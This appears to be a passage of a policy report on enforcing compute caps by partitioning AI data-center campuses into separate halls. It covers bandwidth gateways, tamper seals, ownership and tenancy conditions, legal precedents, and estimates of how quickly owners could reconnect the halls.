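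Cankaya and colleagues intend the device for sites with at least 100,000 accelerators, about the size of a hall. It is still a design, but they expect that a small team of engineers could demonstrate it within a few months. It also relies on physical monitoring of the building to ensure that no other link exists. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the initial cost of recording traffic at the outside link is less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the data center, compared with about 0.2 to 1.5 percent for recording traffic inside it. For every $10 billion of data center cost, that is less than $1 million at the outside link, or $20 million to $150 million inside. This difference is a good reason to put the meters where the hall connects to the outside.

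A hash does not slow anything down, so the gateway needs a limiter as well. Researchers are also looking for ways to rely less on limits. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols that aim to let developers prove that a data center's work consists of separate compartments, without revealing confidential information. The paper attributes this property to inference but not to frontier training.

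#### The high-speed window

Loading a new model requires an occasional period of high speed if the usual limit is set for ordinary inference. As MIRI points out, loading is easy to distinguish from training in one respect, because the data flow in only one direction. The incoming limit can therefore be lifted during that period while the outgoing limit stays in place.

The authority should limit a window by data volume as well as time. A 2-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per value takes up 1 TB and would pass through a 100 Gbit/s line in 80 seconds. In an hour, 45 TB could pass. If the line were equally fast in both directions, that would be enough for 30 complete exchanges between the halls.

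A hall that has trained a model will eventually need to send it out. One outgoing transfer a month would be of little use for joint pretraining, because with 10-second steps the halls would run about 259,000 steps between exchanges, more than 500 times the longest interval in the experiments. Two halls could still use it to merge separately trained models at the end. To prevent that, the authority has to examine what the file contains and where it goes next.

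### The pod design and the price for customers

Lucid Computing's 2026 design divides the data center into single-rack pods of 72 GPUs and puts a bandwidth limiter on each pod, a much finer division than one gateway for each hall. The recommended limit is 1 Gbit/s in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds.

The limit of 1 Gbit/s, or 125 MB/s, is based on an estimate of the most traffic a busy pod could need, and is at least twice that estimate. At full speed, the pod could read about 450,000 tokens per second or write about 100,000. Reading text at that rate needs 5 to 6 MB/s of incoming traffic, including the overhead of internet protocols, and requests with many images might need 30 to 60 MB/s.

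Lucid's design depends on pods being too small to hold a large model in training. The company uses the example of a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its estimate for the current frontier. Training that model would require 480 to 960 TB of memory, and a pod has 13.5 TB of fast memory. One copy of the model would therefore have to span 36 to 71 pods, which would send intermediate results to each other over their slow connections.

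This protection disappears at the scale of a hall. A hall with 128,000 accelerators has as much fast memory as about 1,780 pods, enough for 25 to 50 copies of the 60-trillion-parameter model. If the authority added up the allowances of all those pods, the hall's gateway would get 1.8 Tbit/s, about 150 times what four halls need to train the 2-trillion-parameter model together.

The design's other main component is a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen pod. Pods can't contact each other directly, so with 100 pods, an intermediate result meant for a particular pod would reach it only once in 100 attempts on average. Random routing would be almost useless between four halls, because a message would reach the intended hall once in four attempts on average, and in low-communication training every hall can use every other hall's update.

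Lucid estimates that an evader would need at least 350 times as many GPUs, or 350 times as long, to train the 60-trillion-parameter model across pods. If the owner could assign pods to routers and put only pods with the same part of the model behind one router, random routing would no longer matter and the penalty could fall to about 25 times. Lucid therefore proposes that auditors periodically reassign the pods at random.

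These numbers are weak evidence. Lucid says that an AI research tool generated the analysis, and the company has not yet built or attacked the system. It also sells verification technology. The basic calculation of memory and bandwidth is easy to check, but the penalty in practice could be very different.

The design would change what customers can do, because each pod would become what Lucid calls a "pure inference appliance", which only accepts requests and returns answers. To search the web, use a browser or run a program, a model would have to output a description of the action. Software outside the pod would then carry out the action and send the result back as a new request.

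Ordinary chat, text classification and similar services would need few changes. Lucid expects much more disruption for customers who fine-tune models, install their own software, debug programs interactively or connect a model directly to a database. Researchers with unusual code would face the most disruption.

Random routing also stops pods from reusing earlier computation on a conversation. Normally, the pod running the model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. With random routing, the next request goes to another pod, which has to process everything from the beginning. If an AI agent makes 50 tool calls in a task and the text averages 100,000 tokens per call, the pods process 5 million tokens in total.

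Customers would lose less if each hall had one gateway and no pods. A conversation could stay on the same machines, and developers could still fine-tune models inside the hall. Programs that constantly fetch large files from outside would have to move their data into the hall first.

Images would be a bigger problem. In MIRI's test, two machines with four GPUs in total produced peaks of about 700 KB/s while generating images. A 1 Gbit/s gateway could carry only about 180 such streams, far too few for a hall of 128,000 accelerators. The owner would have to use most of the hall for text or send image customers elsewhere.

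Cankaya and colleagues note that many services send each token separately so that users see the answer appear as the model writes it. This adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, which itself needs only two bytes. A hall should therefore send bare tokens through the gateway and let a server outside add the packaging. This would cut traffic by a factor of about 100, and users would notice no difference.

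### Seals and stored parts

Cuts and gateways work only as long as nobody changes them, and inspectors can't watch every duct. Seals let inspectors find out later whether someone has opened a closed part of the system, but they don't make opening it much harder.

The simplest device is a port blocker, a plastic plug that fits into an empty network socket and comes out only with a special key. Blockers are cheap and help prevent mistakes, because a technician who finds one knows the port is empty on purpose. They offer little protection against a determined owner, who can get another key or use another port.

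Sealing 28,000 ports in every hall would also be tedious, so inspectors can instead seal the few places that all the cables have to pass through. These are the rooms where trunk cables entered the hall, the covers of the plugged ducts, the cabinets with the old patch panels, and the splice enclosures (boxes that protect joints between fibres). A few dozen seals per hall might be enough.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has used several types of seal for decades. Three working principles are relevant here:

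| Seal | How it works | How inspectors check it | Use in a partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal | A wire runs through the closed object and into a two-part metal cap with unique marks inside | They remove it and compare the marks with earlier photographs | Ducts and cabinets that should stay closed for years |
| Passive fibre-loop seal | Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres in a loop at random, which creates a unique pattern of light | They photograph the pattern on site and compare it with the original | Splice enclosures and cable rooms |
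| Electronic fibre-loop seal | The seal sends light pulses through the loop and records the time of every interruption | They read the record on site or remotely | Gateway cabinets and storerooms, which staff sometimes need to open |

Metal seals need no battery and are cheap enough to use in large numbers, but inspectors learn nothing from them until the next visit. Electronic seals cost more and need power, but inspectors can use them to tell an announced afternoon repair from an unreported opening at night. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for electronic seals that transmit their status to inspectors.

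Remote reporting from seals and cameras creates another connection out of the hall. The connection carries very little data, but it still belongs in the inventory. The reports could go through an outgoing diode with its own low limit, or through the main gateway.

Independent testers have managed to defeat many types of seal, so inspectors should use them together with cameras and visits.

Even a perfect seal can't stop an owner who no longer cares about being discovered. In December 2002, North Korea removed IAEA seals and disabled cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear site. The agency found out quickly but couldn't prevent it, and a few weeks later North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Seals on a campus would likewise give the authority a warning, which is useful only if the authority can respond before the owner reconnects the halls.

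The removed transceivers and core switches also need supervision, because leaving them in an unlocked room on the campus would waste much of the work of removing them. The owner can sell them, destroy them or store them under the inspectors' control. Selling them brings in some money but puts them back on the market, where the owner might buy similar ones. Storage makes sense if the partition may be temporary or if the halls will need the parts as spares.

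Under the Iranian agreement, Iran removed about 13,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and stored them at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. It could take machines out only to replace ones that had failed or broken. A hall could have a similar arrangement for transceivers. Their serial numbers would be listed, and each module taken from the store would have to replace a broken one, which the owner would hand over.

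Iran later reduced its cooperation, and in 2022 it removed IAEA cameras. The agency said it could no longer keep track of the country's centrifuges. Inspectors therefore know what is in a monitored store only while monitoring continues, and after a gap they have to count everything again.

Transceivers are much easier to store than centrifuges. All 228,000 from the reference campus would take up about seven cubic metres without packaging. They are also small enough to replace in secret, so the inspectors need to watch deliveries to the campus as well as the storeroom. Storing the transceivers in another city would add some delay, but buying new ones from a supplier could avoid it.

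The table below shows these methods applied to the reference campus, assuming each hall keeps its internal network and has one gateway.

| Path | Cut | What each hall keeps | Seal or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fabric | Unplug 228,000 transceivers, remove about 1,800 core switches and draw out the trunk cables | Its complete internal fabric | Fibre-loop seals on cable rooms, metal seals on plugged ducts, port blockers, parts in monitored storage |
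| Front-end network | Remove all links to other halls and send outside traffic through the gateway | Customer traffic within the limit | Electronic seal on the gateway cabinet, two limiters in series |
| Shared storage | Copy the data to each hall and disconnect the central system | Its own storage | Metal seals on the old patch panels |
| Management network | Install separate control machines in each hall | Full control from inside, status reports through an outgoing diode | Fibre-loop seals on the old connection points |
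| Building controls | Separate the controllers and use simple contacts for shared alarms | Its own cooling and door controls, campus-wide fire alarms | Metal seals on junction boxes |
| Other outside lines and spare fibre | Disconnect them where they enter the building and remove the cable | One declared line to the gateway | Metal seals on entry boxes and ducts |
| Radio | Remove Wi-Fi, wireless cards and rooftop dishes | Wired phones and network connections | Metal seals on empty equipment boxes, radio checks during visits |
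| Model loading | Close the fast incoming line except during approved windows | New models within a volume limit | Incoming diode, electronic seal with a record of openings |
| Drives and machines | Stop unapproved transfers at the door | Repairs and approved deliveries | Numbered seals on transport cases, erased memory, drives left in the hall |

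## Separating ownership, operation and tenancy

If one company owns all four halls of the reference campus, one manager can order technicians to break the seals at both ends of a duct and pull in a new cable. If another company owns the second hall, that company also has to agree, and it may report the plan to the inspectors instead.

How much protection partitioning gives depends on who controls each part of the data center, and a large one rarely has a single owner. Different parties may own the land, the buildings, the chips and the network. An operator runs the site, a tenant rents it, and lenders provide much of the money. Whoever holds the administrator passwords for the network switches can also undo a separation in software, without owning any of the site.

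### Many owners, one cluster

At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at least six organisations stand behind a single cluster:

| Role | Party at Abilene | What it could do to reconnect divided halls |
|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | Lancium | Let crews dig new ducts |
| Buildings | Joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Allow building work and open the cable rooms |
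| Loans | Banks led by JPMorgan | Take over the buildings after a default and appoint one operator |
| Operation of the buildings | Crusoe | Provide technicians and keys |
| Lease, chips and cloud network | Oracle | Buy switches and transceivers, change network settings |
| Use of the computing power | OpenAI | Run one training job in several halls |

Crusoe and Lancium (2026) described how they divide the work when they announced a second campus on the same pattern. Crusoe's law firm, Husch Blackwell, puts the joint venture that owns the buildings at $15 billion. Oracle committed to a long-term lease of the entire campus, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the lease runs for 15 years and that Oracle planned to install 400,000 NVIDIA chips there and make the capacity available to OpenAI. Oracle supplies the cloud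 infrastructure, so it presumably also holds the administrator passwords for the network.

Dividing these roles does not hinder joint training. In November 2026, Oracle said that OpenAI had trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at Abilene (CNA, *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*). Oracle did not say how many buildings the job used. The companies have split ownership, operation and tenancy between them, but each one's role covers the whole campus, so the halls are not separated from one another as a partition requires.

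The Microsoft site next door, which also stands on Lancium's land, comes closest to a campus with rival tenants. Crusoe (2026) expects the site's first building to start in mid-2027.

Microsoft and OpenAI increasingly develop AI separately, and their Texas campuses each have their own gas-fired power plant, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). But the campuses share a landowner and a builder, and Microsoft still holds roughly 27 percent of OpenAI.

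These roles can also change quickly, so a separation that is genuine when an authority approves it could disappear within a month. On 6 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped an expansion at Abilene (detailed in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*). Three weeks later Crusoe announced Microsoft as the tenant next door. In Wyoming, Google bought a whole data center site from Crusoe in one transaction.

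### What a second party adds

Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has a 20 percent chance of being willing to break the rule and reunite the campus. If four owners decide independently, the chance that all of them are willing is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single owner.

Combining two halls is enough to break the cap, though. The chance that at least two of the four owners are willing is 18 percent, almost as high as with a single owner. On these assumptions, separate ownership hardly reduces the risk of two halls being combined, although it greatly reduces the risk of the full gigawatt being restored.

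The actual protection against a pair should be better than that, because willing owners have to find each other, and a company that approaches the wrong neighbour gives a competitor proof of a planned offence. But the owners may not decide independently. A war or a sudden advance by a foreign laboratory could make all four willing at the same time.

Separate control would also mean that more people had to know about a secret reconnection. If it involved 20 people and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be 82 percent. With 20 people in each of two halls, it would fall to 67 percent, and with 20 in each of four halls, to 45 percent. A single owner could use the same 20 people in every hall.

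Rivals also have a commercial reason to refuse, even if no inspector is watching. A developer would have to put a full copy of its unreleased model on machines a competitor controls, or the competitor would have to hand over its hall and stop its own work.

Rivalry makes cooperation more expensive, but competitors can still work together if the price is high enough. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had arranged to rent computing power from Google, one of its main competitors.

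Separate owners mainly protect the seals, since nobody can lay a cable between two halls without access to both buildings. They do much less to stop a single tenant from training across the halls through the gateways, which takes no building work. Preventing that requires either separate tenants or a gateway limit low enough to stop the run even if one tenant occupies every hall.

### How divided halls can come back together

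A single lease is the simplest way to bring several halls back under common control, but other contracts can also do this. At Abilene, Oracle leases the buildings and provides computing capacity to OpenAI. Early reports described a longer chain, with Microsoft as a middleman between Oracle and OpenAI, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe signs $3.4bn joint venture with Blue Owl*.

A developer could use three halls on a partitioned campus under different contracts, leasing one, buying cloud services from the tenant of another and obtaining the third through a reseller. A rule about tenancy therefore has to apply to whoever decides what runs on the machines, whatever the contract is called.

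A tenant can also control a hall's design. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers, so it took control* describes a 1 GW site in Milam County, Texas. SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, builds and owns the site, while OpenAI decides how the accelerators are grouped and connected. If one tenant designed all four halls of a campus, it could make them easy to join later.

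OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy as part of that deal, so the tenant owns a share of its landlord. A landlord partly owned by its tenant has little reason to act as a check on that tenant. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a later lease between the same companies for a site ten times as large.

Shares in a competitor have a similar effect. If reconnecting two halls raised OpenAI's value by $10 billion, a shareholder with 27 percent would gain about $2.7 billion, so it might help even if doing so cost its own AI business $2 billion. A rival with no shares would gain nothing from OpenAI's success and would need direct payment to help.

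A government can order separate owners to act together. In December 1917 the US government took control of the country's railways for the war and ran the competing companies as one system until March 1920. Four American owners might stop one another from reconnecting a campus, but they could not easily refuse a government with the legal power to take over all four halls.

Courts can limit a government's power to seize private property, though perhaps too slowly. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. In that time the reference campus, once reconnected, could complete two training runs of 10^27 FLOP, each taking about 23 days. If a treaty is meant to restrain governments, having separate private owners within one country adds little protection, and foreign inspectors have to provide most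 of it.

### When US air law counts one source

American air-pollution regulators have long had to deal with owners who divide a site to stay below a threshold. Under the Clean Air Act, a "major source" generally needs a permit before construction, with strict pollution controls, monitoring and public participation, while a minor source can use a simpler one.

Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* explains when several activities count as one source. The activities must share an industrial classification code, be located on contiguous or adjacent properties, and be, in the words of the federal regulation, "under the control of the same person (or persons under common control)".

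This test requires all its conditions to hold, whereas any one is enough under MIRI's definition of a chip cluster. The reference campus's halls are in the same industry and next to each other, so the outcome of a test like this would depend entirely on who controls them.

Vantage Data Centers is developing two campuses in San Antonio with two gas-fired power plants and 151 diesel generators. The plants provide 423 MW to the data centers instead of the public grid. The companies involved obtained four minor-source permits, and environmental groups have threatened to sue under the Clean Air Act, according to Texas Public Radio's *Environmental groups threaten Clean Air Act lawsuit over San Antonio data centers* (2026).

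Environmental groups argue that the connected equipment should have counted as major sources. They estimate its maximum possible emissions, rather than its expected emissions, at about 5,600 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 112 times the 50-ton threshold for a major source in an area with San Antonio's ozone classification.

Ownership complicates the argument because another company, VoltaGrid, owns the power plants, as a campaigner for one of the environmental groups explains in Texas Public Radio's *Environmental groups threaten lawsuit over West Side San Antonio data centers* (2026). Vantage says it worked closely with regulators and is committed to complying with the law. Mondaq's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated Or Unchallenged* describes the question as novel and predicts challenges, especially where a data center and power plant share a site, a development plan or an economic dependence.

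The groups sued in September 2026, and no court has settled the question. In November the developers argued that the law unconstitutionally lets private groups exercise executive power (Mehta 2026, *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits*).

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once counted a gas-processing plant and about 100 wells, some of them eight miles away, as one facility because they worked together. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court rejected this and held that "adjacent" refers to physical distance. The EPA's 2019 guidance also relies on physical proximity alone, as Jackson Walker notes. Legislators who want to count halls together because a network connects them have to write that into the law.

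The important precedent on control is a 2018 EPA letter about a Pennsylvania landfill and a neighbouring plant that was to process its gas. The EPA defined control as the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air-pollution rules. It did not consider the plant's dependence on the landfill enough to establish control, and treated the two as separate sources.

That definition suits a compute cap if the legislator changes which decisions it covers. A party should count as controlling a hall if it can dictate what the accelerators run, who enters the cable rooms or how the gateway is configured. Buying electricity from the same supplier would not count as control.

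Owners will learn how to pass any published test. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* advises that the EPA's collected guidance explains how nearby sites under common control can avoid having their emissions added together. A regulator who wants companies to build quickly may help them pass.

Private lawsuits offer some protection when a regulator is reluctant to enforce the rules. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the AI company xAI over gas turbines at a data center power plant in Mississippi. A federal court rejected the government's claim that it could have the case dismissed, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026), although an appeal may follow. A facility cap could likewise let competitors and neighbours sue over halls falsely presented as separate.

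### Orders that keep companies apart

Competition authorities sometimes have to keep two businesses separate even though one company owns both. A hold-separate order requires an independent manager to run one of the businesses in that business's own interest. A monitoring trustee, approved by the authority and paid by the company, checks that the company complies.

Illumina, a maker of DNA-sequencing machines, bought the cancer-testing company Grail in August 2021 while the European Commission was still reviewing the deal. In October the Commission ordered Illumina to keep Grail separate under an independent manager. The companies could not share confidential business information except in limited circumstances, and Illumina had to keep financing Grail. A monitoring trustee supervised the arrangement.

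While the owner looks for buyers and continues to pay the bills, an independent manager could run each hall with separate staff and passwords. This arrangement is weaker as a permanent solution because the owner still profits if the halls work together.

The Illumina case also shows the limits of fines and legal authority. In 2023 the Commission fined Illumina €432 million for closing the deal early, and found that the company had weighed the risk of a fine against the cost of abandoning the purchase. An AI company might make the same calculation if a short period of joint training promised enough profit. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had lacked jurisdiction to review the deal, and the Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine.

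A permanent sale can fail too. When the supermarket chain Albertsons bought Safeway in 2015, the US Federal Trade Commission required the companies to sell 168 stores. Haggen, a much smaller chain, bought 146 of them and went bankrupt within the year. Albertsons then bought dozens of the stores back.

If a hall's new owner ran out of money, the neighbouring owner would probably be the most interested buyer, since it would already know the equipment and have staff nearby. An authority therefore has to check that buyers are financially viable, as well as prohibit agreements to buy the halls back.

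### Ownership behind the company name

Four companies with different names may belong to the same person. Look-through rules therefore count beneficial owners, the people who ultimately profit from or control the companies.

Under the US Treasury's 50 Percent Rule, for example, a company automatically falls under sanctions if sanctioned people together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. If a sanctioned person owns 50 percent of company A, which owns 50 percent of company B, the rule covers B as well, although the person's share of B's profits is only 25 percent.

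A fixed threshold is weak because an owner can keep 49 percent and still have great influence. The Treasury dealt with this when it lifted sanctions on En+, the parent company of the aluminium producer Rusal, in January 2019. The sanctioned businessman Oleg Deripaska had reduced his stake from about 70 percent to just under 45, but the Treasury also required a limit on his voting rights, a majority of independent directors and ongoing reports. Independent trustees took over voting the shares of some people and organisations connected with him.

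A rule for halls should also count votes, board seats and family ties, with a threshold much lower than 50 percent. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would have no effect at a 50 percent threshold, while at 5 percent it would clearly prevent the two companies from counting as independent. But large index funds hold more than 5 percent of many listed American companies, so a strict 5 percent limit would prevent nearly any two of those companies from counting as independent. The rule could exempt investors who appoint no directors and have no say in how a hall operates.

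### Minimum conditions and their cost

The conditions below combine these lessons and apply to any two halls that together exceed the cap. The costs are rough estimates for the reference campus.

| Subject | Draft condition | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial owners | Nobody holds more than 5 percent of the votes or profits in both halls, except passive funds | New owners must raise about $16 billion per hall |
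| Staff | Nobody works for both halls or takes instructions from the other hall's owner | Up to $60 million a year for the campus |
| Credentials | Each hall has its own administrator accounts, and nobody holds accounts in both | Probably a few million dollars, plus slower repairs |
| Maintenance contractors | Different firms maintain the networks, cabling and locks | Lost bulk discounts and shared spare parts |
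| Tenants | Nobody decides what runs in both halls, whether through a lease, a cloud contract or a reseller | About $560 million for each hall that stands empty for three months |
| Future agreements | No buy-back option, joint lease or loan term can bring both halls under one party | A lower sale price and fewer buyers after a bankruptcy |

The estimate for a new owner is based on Abilene, where a $15 billion joint venture for 1.2 GW implies about $3.1 billion for a 250 MW building. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle's 400,000 chips would cost about $40 billion. At that price, 128,000 chips would cost about $12.8 billion.

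Most of this is a transfer, because the seller receives the money. The lasting cost is more expensive financing. Lenders offered much better terms for OpenAI's data centers when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware. If three new owners each borrowed $16 billion and paid one percentage point more in interest, the extra cost would total about $480 million a year.

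Staff are cheap by comparison. Crusoe and Lancium expect their 1 GW campus in Childress, Texas, to create just over 100 permanent jobs. Even if each hall needed that many people, the campus would hire only about 300 more, at a cost of $60 million a year assuming $200,000 per person.

Separate contractors are harder to arrange because few firms can repair the newest accelerators. The manufacturer could service every hall if its technicians worked under escort and had no access to cable rooms or gateways. Its remote access would need similar limits, because a single support account with access to every hall would defeat the condition on credentials.

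The condition on tenants is probably the most expensive. A developer that wants a full gigawatt would have to give up three quarters of the campus, and the owners would need to find three unrelated customers. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, an empty hall would cost its owner about $6 million a day in revenue. The owner would lose less if it could quickly switch the hall to inference for many small customers.

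The halls can still share land and a grid connection, which avoids some of the cost of separating them. A landowner such as Lancium does not need passwords or keys to the cable rooms. One bank can also lend to several owners, as long as it cannot put two halls under the same operator after a default.

Abilene would need major changes to meet these conditions. Under a 300 MW cap, Oracle could keep only two of the eight buildings, and OpenAI could use only two. The law would have to override a 15-year lease, and the companies would probably demand compensation. The future Microsoft campus next door would need a different operator from Oracle's buildings, and Microsoft would have to sell most of its stake in OpenAI.

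## How quickly the links could be restored

Restoration time is the time from the decision to reconnect a partitioned campus's halls to the point when they can train one model together again. It determines how long other parties have to respond to a broken seal. It can range from a few minutes to more than a year, depending on how much of the network the owner needs, what the crews removed and whether replacement parts are on site.

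### From one cable to the full fabric

Low-communication training of the 2-trillion-parameter model needs about 12 Gbit/s per hall. An 800 Gbit/s link has 67 times that capacity, so one cable could join two halls, and four cables in a ring could join the whole reference campus.

The owner may not need a cable between the halls to reconnect them. If each hall has a 100 Gbit/s outside line behind a limiter, a technician can bypass the limiter with a cable in a few minutes, and the halls can then exchange updates through any outside server. The authority can make this harder by requiring equipment on the outgoing line that physically cannot exceed the permitted rate. The owner would then need new modules at both ends of the line and the telecoms company's help.

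The full fabric has about 114,000 links to the campus core, but ordinary data-parallel training needs only a tiny fraction of them. Each hall has to send 6 TB per step, which 60 links of 800 Gbit/s could carry in one second, so a 10-second step would take at most 11 seconds. A ring of four halls would need 240 links in total, or 0.2 percent of the original number. A model ten times as large would need 2,400 links if the step time stayed the same.

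The other links give the operator more flexibility, but an owner in a hurry could start training without them and add more links during the run. An authority that based its warning time on how long the full fabric takes to restore would therefore expect far more warning than it would get.

### Undoing each cut

The table below gives rough estimates, excluding testing, for 50 workers on the reference campus working day and night with all parts at hand. The estimates assume one minute to plug in a transceiver, two person-hours to mount a switch, five minutes to splice a ribbon of 12 fibres, and one day for a crew of four to install a trunk cable. They also assume that each crew digs 50 metres of new trench per day, on routes of 500 metres.

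| What the crews did | One link | 240 links | Full fabric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed software settings | minutes | minutes | minutes to hours |
| Turned the mirrors of optical circuit switches | seconds | seconds | minutes |
| Unplugged the transceivers | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 days |
| Removed the core switches as well | a few minutes | under an hour | 2 to 6 days |
| Cut the trunk cables once | 1 to 2 hours | half a day | 1 to 11 days |
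| Removed the trunk cables | half a day | 1 to 2 days | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Destroyed the ducts as well | half a day | 1 to 2 days | 2 to 8 weeks |

The mirrors switch in milliseconds, according to Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google, who described the company's TPU v4 clusters in 2023. Most of the delay comes from the transceivers, which have to detect the light again and re-establish the link.

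Removing the core switches would delay reconnection by less than the time needed to rebuild the core, because technicians could bypass it by joining the trunk cables directly with patch cables. This would take about 57 hours and need only 57,000 links, since each would run straight from one hall to another. Rebuilding the core would take about 72 hours to mount 1,800 switches and another 76 hours to plug in the transceivers.

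The range for trunk cables is wide because the number of fibres per link depends on the transceiver. The four halls have between 36 and 264 trunk cables, each with 576 ribbons. If the owner removed a long section instead of making one cut, every fibre would need two splices. Fifty splicing machines and trained operators may also be harder to find than 50 people who can plug in a module.

The type of cut makes little difference to how quickly a small connection could be restored. Even if the crews had destroyed every duct, a contractor could lay a cable across the ground between neighbouring halls in an afternoon. A 144-fibre cable is enough for 60 two-fibre links. Restoration would take weeks only if the trunk cables were gone and the full fabric had to be restored.

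### Delivery times in 2026

New parts can take much longer to arrive than to install. Network World's *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here’s how to cope* (2026) quotes an analyst who says that companies used to waiting 30 to 45 days for data center equipment now wait 6, 12 or 18 months. The shortage began with memory chips but also affects switches, which contain them. According to Converge Digest, the switch maker Arista said that 52-week lead times were becoming common for key components and warned that the shortages could last one to two years.

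Orders for optical networking equipment that once took about three months now generally take 12 to 15 months, and some take 18 months or longer, according to figures from the network operator RETN in EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026).

The bottleneck for transceivers is their components, especially lasers. The market research firm TrendForce reported laser lead times extending beyond 2027 in *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025). Lumentum, a major laser manufacturer, has sold out of its optoelectronic products through early 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight*. Lumentum's chief executive said new production capacity takes three to five years to build.

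Large customers wait 20 weeks for fibre and small ones up to a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber*. A manufacturer quoted in Fierce Network's *Here’s how big the fiber shortage really is* estimated a wait of more than 60 weeks for ribbon cable, the type best suited to dense connections between halls.

These figures are waiting times for an ordinary customer. The reference campus would need only a small share of the industry's output. TrendForce forecast shipments of nearly 63 million transceivers of 800 Gbit/s and above for 2026. At that rate, the world would produce the 228,000 modules for the full fabric in about 32 hours.

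The campus's trunk cables would need less than one day of global fibre production. With routes of 500 metres, they would contain between 114,000 and 910,000 kilometres of fibre. TrendForce expects global demand of 577 million fibre-kilometres in 2026 and a shortfall of 180 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *GLW, VZ, COHR In Focus As AI Fiber Shortage Drives Prices Higher* (2026). That implies a supply of about 397 million, or about 1.1 million a day.

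A large AI company could therefore avoid most of the wait by diverting parts from another campus under construction or paying another customer for its place in the queue. A government could requisition the parts. Long delivery times offer real protection only against an owner with no other large projects and no powerful supporters.

Today's long delivery times for fibre are temporary. TrendForce expects the shortage to last until at least 2028, but once supply catches up, restoring the links might take one to three months instead of a year. An authority that relied on this delay to keep the halls separate would have to check delivery times regularly.

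#### Spares already on the campus

If the owner keeps the old transceivers on the campus, delivery takes almost no time and crews can start work within the hour. Keeping them in a monitored store in another city might add a day or two for transport, provided that the owner can get them out.

Some spares have to stay in the halls for repairs. Patel and Nishball explain that operators of large clusters keep spare machines running and spare components on site because parts fail so often. If every link in a hall's own two-tier network is optical, one hall of the reference campus has about 256,000 links and about 512,000 transceivers, two per link. A 1 percent reserve would be about 5,000 transceivers.

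Joining the four halls with 240 links would take 120 modules from each hall, a small part of that reserve. Some spares may have too short a range to link halls, but a hall this large also needs longer-range modules. The authority could require the owner to account for every spare, which would help reveal a large withdrawal, but it could hardly prevent the owner from using 120 modules already in the building.

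### The estimate

For a given number of links, the basic estimate is:

> restoration time = delivery time + (links × minutes per link ÷ technicians) + testing

At two minutes per link, 50 technicians would need 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours, to do the manual work on 100,000 links. The reference campus's 114,000 links would take them 76 hours. Keeping 50 people at work day and night requires at least three shifts. With only one eight-hour shift a day, the 100,000 links would take more than eight days.

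The following table starts from 100,000 links and changes one input at a time. It assumes three days of testing and, where the owner has to order parts, 20 weeks for delivery.

| Change | Handwork | Total with parts on site | Total with parts on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 days | 6 days | 146 days |
| 200,000 links | 5.6 days | 9 days | 149 days |
| 10 minutes per link | 13.9 days | 17 days | 157 days |
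| 10 technicians | 13.9 days | 17 days | 157 days |
| 200 technicians | 0.7 days | 4 days | 144 days |
| 14 days of testing | 2.8 days | 17 days | 157 days |
| Delivery in one year | 2.8 days | not applicable | 371 days |

In the basic case where parts must be ordered, delivery makes up 96 percent of the total restoration time. If the parts are on site, the restoration time depends about equally on how long each link takes, how many technicians there are and how well the first tests go. The owner can hire more technicians fairly easily, at least until they get in each other's way in the core room.

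Two minutes per link is a reasonable estimate only if the cables are still in place and each link needs only a transceiver at each end. Patel and Nishball call the initial cabling extremely time-consuming when a link connects different racks up to 50 metres apart. A technician who had to lay, label and connect the cables could easily need ten minutes or more per cable.

For a connection of 240 links, the manual work would take 10 minutes with the full crew or eight hours with one technician. The parts can come from the halls' own spares, so preparing the route and testing the links would take most of the time.

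#### xAI's Colossus as an upper bound

The fastest large cluster builds show how long the work takes when almost nothing is in place. In 2024 xAI converted an old factory in Memphis into Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, announced on 22 July that training had started and on 2 September that the whole cluster was online, 122 days after the project began. NVIDIA said 19 days passed between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training.

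Those 19 days probably did not cover all 100,000 GPUs. If they ended on 22 July, the first rack arrived in early July, and the complete cluster took about two months. That time included installing the machines and bringing up their power and cooling, which a partitioned campus would not have to repeat.

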